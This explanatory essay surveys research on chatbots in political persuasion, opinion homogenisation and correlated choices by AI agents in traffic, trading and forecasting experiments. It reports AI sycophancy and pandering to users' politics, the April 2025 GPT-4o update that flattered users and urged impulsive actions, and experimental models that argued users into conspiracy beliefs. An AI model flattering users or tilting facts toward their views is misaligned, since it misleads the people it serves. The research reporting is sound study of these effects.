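A campaign can openly offer voters a chatbot rather than use one in secret, but many people dislike the idea. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether people were told they would talk to a human or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

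People found contact from a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly trying to persuade people had the same effects.

These answers concern an imagined conversation, and people may react differently to a real one. The chatbot did not consistently reduce people's willingness to take part, even though they disapproved of it. In the fundraising part of the research by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people enjoyed talking to Claude more than talking to professional canvassers, and rated Claude as more empathetic. Out of a £1 bonus, people who talked to Claude gave Save the Children 21 pence more than a control group did, while those who talked to a canvasser gave seven pence more. About four and a half months later,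 neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

An obvious political allegiance may be a bigger handicap. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Voters will presumably expect a party's chatbot to be biased, so it may persuade them less than a general-purpose chatbot they consider neutral.

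### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In a typical experiment, such as *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a participant describes a conspiracy theory and the evidence they find convincing, and the model responds to that evidence. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This is somewhat larger than the effect of the open conversation about basic income in their own study.

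Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. The model's arguments therefore probably cause most of the effect, and participants do not seem to be simply deferring to a machine.

Chatbots can also reduce belief in a conspiracy theory while it is still spreading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, already held conspiratorial views about the event. A conversation with a model reduced their belief compared with control groups that discussed something irrelevant or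 read a fact sheet. In some analyses but not others, these people were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

Models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a model that argued for or against it. The researchers then told participants where the model had deceived them and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation.

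The limits on reach apply to these benefits too, because someone who is sure that the government staged a shooting may not want to discuss it with a chatbot. But people do ask chatbots about doubtful claims on their own initiative, as many did before the midterms. The trials cannot show how often such checks correct a false belief, because the researchers started the conversations.

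## Do AI answers make opinions more alike?

Two opposite predictions have been made about how chatbots will affect the range of opinion in a society. One is that people will get much the same answer from the same few models, so opinions will drift towards the most common view. This would be homogenisation, a fall in the variety of views, wording or choices across a population. The other is that chatbots will give answers that match each user's existing views, so people who already disagree will move further apart.

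Farrell and colleagues point out that markets and bureaucracies once prompted a similar dispute. The sociologist Max Weber feared they would make society deadeningly uniform. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight.

### Why either could happen

A model's most likely answer to an open question tends to be a common one, and training on human ratings can narrow the range of answers further. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a cautious answer about nuclear power and 40 prefer a bold one. If training only maximised the average rating, the model would always give the cautious answer and never the one that 40% of raters prefer. Real training has a less extreme effect, but in the same direction.

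Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a related weakness in reward models, the software that predicts human ratings during training. Twenty-five people judged each example, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings less well where people's tastes differed.

Ratings can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If raters give higher marks to answers they agree with, training rewards agreement. To flatter people with different politics, a model needs some clue to what each of them thinks, and many users provide one. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. A chatbot with memory can use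 such a remark in later conversations.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* mathematically models an AI adviser that aims both to be accurate and to please. This adviser has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who know this can correct for the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information.

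### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists *u* and *v* of two answers by their cosine similarity,

$\cos(u,v)=\dfrac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the answers have nothing in common. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen even produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

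For comparison, the researchers gave the similarity of answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles an advertisement for phone cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore reanalysed the original answers with a stricter comparison, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. The answers were therefore more alike than the stricter comparison would predict, but by much less than the first comparison implied.

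The most famous example, metaphors about time, was even more uniform than Jiang and colleagues had described. They reported two main groups of metaphors, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

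Neither study compared the models with people, who have also long compared time to a river. Models can also give more varied answers when asked. Asking them to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, although the total number of ideas did not reliably increase. A company could add such a request to its chatbot's hidden instructions.

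### Similar letters, opposite opinions

People can express different opinions in similar wording. If two neighbours disagree about a new bypass and both have ChatGPT write to the council, their letters may share a structure, a tone and much of their vocabulary, even though one neighbour wants the road built and the other doesn't.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version of each paragraph, working from the person's rating of the proposal, notes or finished paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

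More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 22 of 29 measures, such as the writer's apparent confidence, education or mood, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than the unassisted ones. This was partly because AI helped most where the original was weakest. Writers who had sounded unconfident gained about 18 points on a 100-point confidence scale, while those who already sounded confident gained less than three.

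Yet AI also made the writers' political opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. If everyone wrote this way, public debate could seem both more uniform and more divided even though nobody had changed their mind. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but in a follow-up study, warning writers about this effect did not make them edit more or choose their own paragraph more often.

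Writing with AI can also change what people think. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted both the text and the writers' views. To find out how this happens, the researchers analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested next words that favoured one side.

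People often had not yet formed an opinion when a suggestion appeared, so they judged the suggestion and built on it instead. Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that the essay would mention it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

Bhat and colleagues deliberately made their assistant opinionated and ran it on GPT-3, an old model, so their experiment shows one way opinions could converge, but not how much they do. An assistant that suggests the same topics to everyone could narrow what people write about. It would also have to favour the same views with everyone to move their opinions in the same direction.

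### Which way do models lean?

Researchers usually measure a model's political slant by giving it survey questions with fixed answers, or by having people or other models grade its written answers. Earlier studies often found a left-liberal tendency. *Are AI chatbots politically biased* (Hindi, 2026) reports that a Washington Post analysis in the summer of 2026 again found clear leanings in many models. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides.

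In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch compared chatbot conversations with survey data on people's political views. In his analysis, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged conversations towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. All of them steered people away from the most extreme positions, even when they knew the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". Even if the results are right, a chatbot can steer a conversation towards the centre without changing the user's views.

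The slant also depends on the task. When Atkinson and Saproza had Gemini match German voters with parties, it recommended the far-right AfD too often, which one would not expect from a general left-leaning score.

Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten disputed topics, changing only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side that typically uses the term, with an average gap of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services, produced a gap of 1.14 points, although those questions differed in more than one phrase.

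Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 17% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4% for closed ones. Among closed models in the multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 21% of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. For the downloadable models, multiple-choice and written answers favoured the same side only 71% of the time. A single score for a model's politics is therefore hard to interpret without the questions that produced it.

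A slant may influence people less if they notice it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with a chatbot about economic misconceptions. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back instead of disengaging.

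*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no reliable link between how neutral people considered models and how much the models persuaded them. But it measured only people's existing views, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison changed those views at random, which is a better test of cause and effect. If politicians keep accusing chatbots of bias, some voters may resist the chatbots' influence or switch to one that shares their politics. Either way, a slant common to many chatbots would do less to make opinions alike.

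### Do chatbots tell people what they want to hear?

Models do adjust their political answers to the user's politics. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told the models that a user was liberal or conservative, the answers given to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6) on the five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

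In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots adapt to users' politics even when users never state their ideology. They had another model play people with five kinds of political views, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Depending on the user's politics, they also recommended different news sources and books, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the far-right persona.

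But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to win the chatbot over and stop once they had succeeded or given up, and most people do not treat a chatbot as a debate opponent. Bisbee and colleagues studied real users, scoring the wording of 7,674 political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). For each point higher a user scored, the chatbot scored about 0.32 higher. Users at opposite ends of the scale would therefore get answers about 0.64 points apart, a third of the distance between their own scores. Using the same terms as someone is also only a weak form of agreement.

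Models may agree more readily with one political side than the other. In experiments reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), four downloadable models adopted a left-wing persona's position 48% of the time in the first turn and 82% by the fifth. For a radical-right persona, the share rose only from 9% to 19%. If people on both sides responded alike to agreement and resistance, these models would reinforce left-wing users' views and pull radical-right users towards the left.

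The best evidence on how agreeable chatbots affect people comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeing one made them less so. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased. They enjoyed the validation it gave them, but it changed their attitudes by presenting facts from only one side.

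A commercial chatbot may be less one-sided than one that researchers have made sycophantic, but research on other subjects suggests that ordinary chatbots are often too agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the queries involved deception or illegal acts.

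In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 8, 10 and 12 makes the person surer of the guess without bringing them closer to the rule. In the study, people's confidence rose, and an unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one told to give confirming examples.

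### Memory and personalised advice

Memory could make sycophancy worse by giving a chatbot months of information about a user. So far, the Algorithms+Elections Project has found only a small effect on ChatGPT's election answers, which memory moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's party.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how people respond to personalisation over time. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

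As the days went by, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, but this happened just as much without personalisation. In a test of overreliance, personalisation also did not make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions. At first, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. But those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed personal information faster, which would give it more information to use later.

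The study did not cover politics and lasted only five days, but it is evidence against the assumption that a chatbot automatically gains more influence over people by knowing more about them.

### How tailored answers can still bring people together

A chatbot's answers can lean towards each user's opinion and still make users' opinions more alike. Suppose one user is at 5 on a five-point scale about immigration and another is at 1. The chatbot gives the first an answer at 3.7 and the second an answer at 3.1. This gap of 0.6 points is about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5's. If each user moves a tenth of the way towards the answer they received, they end up at 4.87 and 1.21, and the distance between them falls from 4 points to 3.66.

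In general, if people move part of the way towards the answers they get, their opinions become more alike whenever the answers vary less than their own views. This would reconcile the evidence that chatbots tailor their answers with Burn-Murdoch's finding that they steer people away from extremes.

But people don't always move towards an answer's position. Someone at 4 who hears three new arguments for their own side may move to 4.5, even if the chatbot's overall position was 3.7. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest this can happen when an answer's facts are one-sided. Whether a tailored answer unites or divides people may therefore depend less on how closely it matches their views than on whether it includes the best evidence against those views.

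### When is agreement a good thing?

If chatbots lead more people to accept well-supported facts, opinions become more alike but the public is better informed. It would be good, for example, if people stopped believing that vaccines cause autism. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never endorse this claim or conspiracy theories about rigged elections, although people who post on social media are more likely than the general public to hold such beliefs.

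Losing minority views about what matters is different, because questions about assisted dying or the right level of immigration do not have a correct answer that everyone should eventually reach. Many disputes mix facts and values, and a model can fail to separate them. Support for rent control was one of the misconceptions that DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct, in line with the consensus among academic economists. Economists can say what rent control does to the supply of housing, but a tenant may accept their findings and still think that security for people already living in a city matters more than the effect on supply. A chatbot that treats this tenant as misinformed is mistaking a value judgement for a factual error.

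Even on factual questions, agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a common source. If 1,000 people separately look into something and reach the same conclusion, that is a good reason to believe it, but if they all asked the same chatbot, their agreement adds little to its one answer. Farrell and colleagues suggest building systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other. This would preserve some variety if the models really differ.

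### Text, answers and beliefs

The evidence suggests that AI makes text more alike. Models give similar answers to open-ended requests, and people who write with their help sound more alike. Political answers seem to diverge somewhat because models adjust them to the user, but they often span a narrower range than users' own views. It is unclear whether AI makes people's beliefs more alike or more divided. In short experiments, sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and disagreeable ones made them less extreme, but researchers had designed the chatbots to behave that way.

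None of these experiments followed the opinions of a whole population over several years. A good test would give chatbots to randomly chosen people, or whole towns, and track how much opinions vary as well as the average. Detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation of an attitude would require about 3,000 people in each group, assuming answers follow a bell curve and researchers want an 80% chance of finding the effect.

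It is also becoming harder to collect opinions and writing that AI has not influenced. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers and so did not use them as a comparison.

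## What happens when millions follow the same AI advice?

A chatbot can lead people to make the same choice even if their opinions stay as varied as before. Suppose a city has two emergency departments, and one evening there is a four-hour wait at the northern one and a one-hour wait at the southern one. A chatbot that recommends the southern department gives good advice to anyone with a sprained wrist. If ten people follow it, each saves about three hours, but if 300 do, they spend the night in a packed waiting room while the northern department empties.

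The waiting times were accurate, and the advice failed only because so many people took it. John Burrows had the same problem with his potatoes in 1844. Testing one answer for one person cannot detect this problem, because the harm comes from correlated choices, meaning choices that tend to match because they share a cause, such as the same adviser.

### How a small correlation adds up

Let *N* be the number of people, *p* the chance that each of them acts, and *r* the correlation between any two people's choices, which is 0 if the choices are unrelated and 1 if they always match. On average *Np* people act, whatever the correlation. What changes is how far the number strays from that average. Its variance, the average squared distance from *Np*, is

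$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$

as Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show. Each person's choice has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so *N* people contribute *Np*(1 − *p*). Every pair of people then adds a little more if their choices are correlated. Among a million people there are about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation can outweigh everything the individuals contribute.

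For example, suppose a million households own electric cars, and each has a 50% chance of charging at six in the evening. If they decide independently, the variance is 250,000 and the standard deviation is 500, so the number of cars charging will nearly always be within 1,500 of half a million. If *r*, the correlation between any two households' decisions, is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 50,000, a hundred times larger.

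A little shared advice is enough to produce that correlation. Suppose one household in ten leaves the decision to the same AI agent, which charges either all of its customers' cars or none, while the other households each toss a coin. Two households' choices are linked only if both use the agent, as 1% of pairs do, so *r* is 0.01. The coin-tossers charge about 450,000 cars, and the agent adds either 100,000 or none. A grid with room for 510,000 cars would practically never fail if everyone tossed coins, but with the agent it would fail on half of all evenings, whenever the agent charged its customers' cars.

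A shared adviser can also overload a system by raising *p*, the chance that each person acts. Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four AI agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with limited room. If four agents each tossed a coin to decide, they would overload a resource with room for two in 31% of rounds. Agents running on smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and those on larger models in 73%, although the runs with larger models also differed in other ways.

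This is weak evidence that the agents' choices were correlated. In another set of runs, three agents told to be optimistic asked for a single place about 90% of the time and overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds. At a 90% rate, they would overload it in 97% of rounds even if they chose independently.

### Why a bigger crowd may be no wiser

Correlation also limits what a group can learn by pooling its judgements. If *s* is the standard deviation of one person's estimate, the variance of the average of *N* estimates is

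$s^2\left[\dfrac{1-r}{N}+r\right]$

The first part shrinks as the crowd grows, because the mistakes that people make separately tend to cancel out. The second part, *s*²*r*, comes from mistakes they share and stays the same however many people join.

Suppose residents estimate the cost of a bridge, and a typical estimate is off by £10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by £1 million, and the average of 10,000 by £100,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because many residents asked the same chatbot, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by £5.1 million, and adding another 9,900 estimates only reduces that to £5.0 million.

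People can sometimes do better by sharing a source. If everyone copied a model whose typical error was £4 million, their errors would be perfectly correlated, but they would still do better than that crowd of 10,000. The danger is greatest when a model is no more accurate than the group whose judgement it replaces.

The loss can also be expressed as an effective number of independent forecasters, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*], where *N* is the number of forecasters and *r* is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to copies of a small model that bet against each other on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 40 copies were no more accurate than markets of five, or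 than one copy answering alone.

Much of the correlation came from training on people's preferences. In a larger model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. Combining two different models cut the correlation to about 0.40. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The quiz focused on common misconceptions, which may make the models look more alike than they would on other questions.

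### Correlated forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, and whether human forecasters have picked up those mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

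That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so part of every error comes from the outcome itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared a source. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions. A fairer test would compare the models with individual Metaculus forecasters on identical questions.

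To see whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, the community's forecasts shifted only 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every ten-point gap between them, which is indistinguishable from zero.

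The test was too weak to settle the matter. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it used the first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to a model. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

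Spiro also compared the kinds of question that people and models got wrong. The patterns were similar before ChatGPT and less similar afterwards, which suggests that models learned their biases from people. But this result covers only five categories of question, with 60 questions from the later period.

### Two roads and one warning

The best experiment on shared advice is a traffic game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents choose between two identical roads every morning for 60 days. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes

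$20+80\,\dfrac{n}{N}$ minutes.

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. If all 50 take the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes.

Each agent was a separate call to the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. Its prompt contained the rules, its own road and travel time on the last five days, and a message that went to every agent. The researchers tried four versions of the message, with ten runs of each.

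When agents received no message, almost all of those that had been stuck in traffic switched roads the next day, and the traffic jam moved with them. Trips averaged 96 minutes. They averaged 71 minutes when the message gave the previous day's travel times for both roads, and 64 minutes when it only named the road that had been less crowded.

The fourth version added one sentence to that tip, warning that many drivers would see the same information and switch to the quieter road, which might then become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents took the same road day after day, leaving the other nearly empty. Each agent apparently expected the others to switch, so hardly any did. In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of the reasons they gave.

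With 47 cars on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but could cut that to 26.4 by ignoring the warning and switching alone. The agents could see from their own history how slow their road was, yet the jam still hadn't cleared when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Choosing a road by coin toss each morning would have given an average of 60.8 minutes, shorter than with any of the four messages.

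Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with 15 warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the quieter road, compared with 4% of those that get the warning. If 30% get the warning, the share choosing the quieter road is close to half (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%).

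### People and agents on the same roads

People handled the warning easily. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 participants in groups of 20 and paid them more for shorter trips. The six groups that saw the travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that got the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Choosing roads by coin toss would give about the same average. Participants didn't need to be clever to achieve this, because some nearly always took the quieter road, others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced out. The agents lacked this variety. Of 100 agents that got the warning in groups of 20, 98 took the quieter road less than 10% of the time.

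Another 240 people then shared the roads with AI agents, and everyone got the tip with the warning.

| AI agents among 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

When 15 of the 20 drivers were AI agents, the agents nearly always chose the same road, and the five people learned to take the other. With that split, the drive takes 80 minutes on the agents' road and 40 minutes on the other. The people knew that some of the drivers were AI, but not how many. On average they guessed a share of 63–69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

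The overall average doesn't show this unequal burden. With ten agents, a traffic planner would see an average of 61.9 minutes and conclude that the roads were working well, although the agents' trips took nine minutes longer than the people's. If real agents behaved like this, customers who delegated their choices would have slower trips, which would make trips faster for people who chose for themselves.

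The warning affected other models in the same direction but usually less strongly. It added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided getting stuck when it reasoned before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But reasoning does not reliably prevent this. The newer GPT-6 Luna did not get stuck when it answered without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it got stuck in all ten runs, and the tip alone was enough to cause this.

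The game may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers told every agent to consider how others might react, and no group combined different models. A real navigation company could also send half its users each way, which no agent in the game could do.

### Do models follow the crowd?

The agents in the traffic game made similar choices because they reasoned in similar ways from the same message, not because they copied each other. Herding is a different cause of correlation, in which people or agents see what others have done and imitate it. The evidence on whether models herd is conflicting.

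In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic investor experiments using AI agents in place of people. The agents relied more on their own private information than people do and followed market trends less, so AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the agents still herded under some conditions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that most models kept prices near an asset's true value in an experimental market where human traders typically produce bubbles and crashes. The AI traders' final results were more alike than people's. In contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found pronounced behavioural tendencies in its simulated traders and suggests that they learned these from human writing about markets.

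*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports strong herding among LLM agents in a version of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Agents picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. On average, these counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices four to nine times as far as download counts had shifted people's choices. In 15 of 16 groups, people's choices had moved back towards the songs they liked independently, while the agents' choices showed no consistent recovery.

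More capable models herded less. Three of the 13 models were slightly more predictable than people when songs were listed by popularity. The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to real music in 2006, while the agents only read lyrics.

The results may differ because the agents had different information. Hansen and Lee's agents had private information to weigh against the crowd. Hashemi and colleagues' agents had to pick four songs knowing only their titles, apart from the recommendation counts, and a count is more informative than a title. If this explanation is right, models would herd most when they have the least information of their own.

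An experiment with real money found both herding and variety. For 21 days in 2026, the company DXRG let 3,505 customers fund AI agents, all using the same model, that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same currency within one hour. The agents had not communicated, but each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the others saw. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten agents sold the same currency within ten minutes.

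Customers could choose their own strategy and level of risk, which kept the agents from all trading in the same direction. Barton and colleagues found that 93% of trades occurred in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the currency. A single sale among hundreds of purchases is enough for a period to count, so this measure can overstate how much the agents differed. The researchers work for the company, and they could not separate the effect of the shared model from the ordinary excitement of a speculative market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, concludes that nobody has tested whether such traders would mostly herd or act independently in live markets.

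### When better models make a market riskier

Models that rely less on the crowd can still make the same choices if they all analyse the facts in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how each departed from a rule of buying when the price was too low and selling when it was too high. More capable models departed from this rule in more similar ways, whether or not they came from the same company. The researchers estimate that pooling any number of such models could remove only about half of the variance. The trend is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

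The researchers then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely. Acting alike helped because the AI traders had roughly accurate information about that value.

The result reversed when every AI trader also received eight false comments each round saying that the estimate of the asset's true value was 25–30% too high. Prices in markets with only AI traders then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders, because the AI traders all made the same mistake, while random traders' mistakes partly cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini.

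Three models are too few to separate capability from other differences, such as how cautiously each one trades, although that ordering fits the study's title. The false comments also included an instruction to use the lower value, so a model that followed instructions more faithfully would have done worse. There is firmer evidence that similarity between traders helped when their information was good and did harm when it was bad.

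### One update for every user

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally showed how quickly one change to a model can reach all its users. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on the 24th and finished the next day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

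Several changes that had each looked good separately may have combined to cause this. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though their approval was a poor safeguard because flattery raises it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

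The update did not push everyone towards the same action. It could have encouraged both an employee about to resign in anger and a manager about to sack that employee. But it may still have raised *p*, the chance of acting on impulse in the formula, for a huge number of people at once. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people acted differently as a result.

The same central control let OpenAI fix the problem quickly. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and, starting on Monday, restored the previous version over about 24 hours. Nobody could have corrected the habits of millions of separate human advisers in that time. But a company can fix a fault only after somebody notices it, and the sycophantic answers were easy to notice. A slight bias in advice about savings or voting might go unnoticed and last much longer.

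### When everyone needs to choose the same thing

Correlation is useful when people gain by making the same choice. Suppose 1,000 volunteers want to search for a missing child and could meet at the school or the station. If each tosses a coin, about 500 wait at each place. If a chatbot sends everyone to the school, they can start at once, and the station would have worked just as well. The formula for variance still applies, but the volunteers now want a large variance, because the best outcomes are 1,000 people at the school or none.

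As with the notice about the mayor, a public message would work even better, because the volunteers would know that the others had received it too. For many other questions, what anyone else does makes no difference. If a million people ask how long to cook chicken, they should all get the same correct answer, and the only serious danger is that the answer is wrong.

### Bank runs, elections and emergencies

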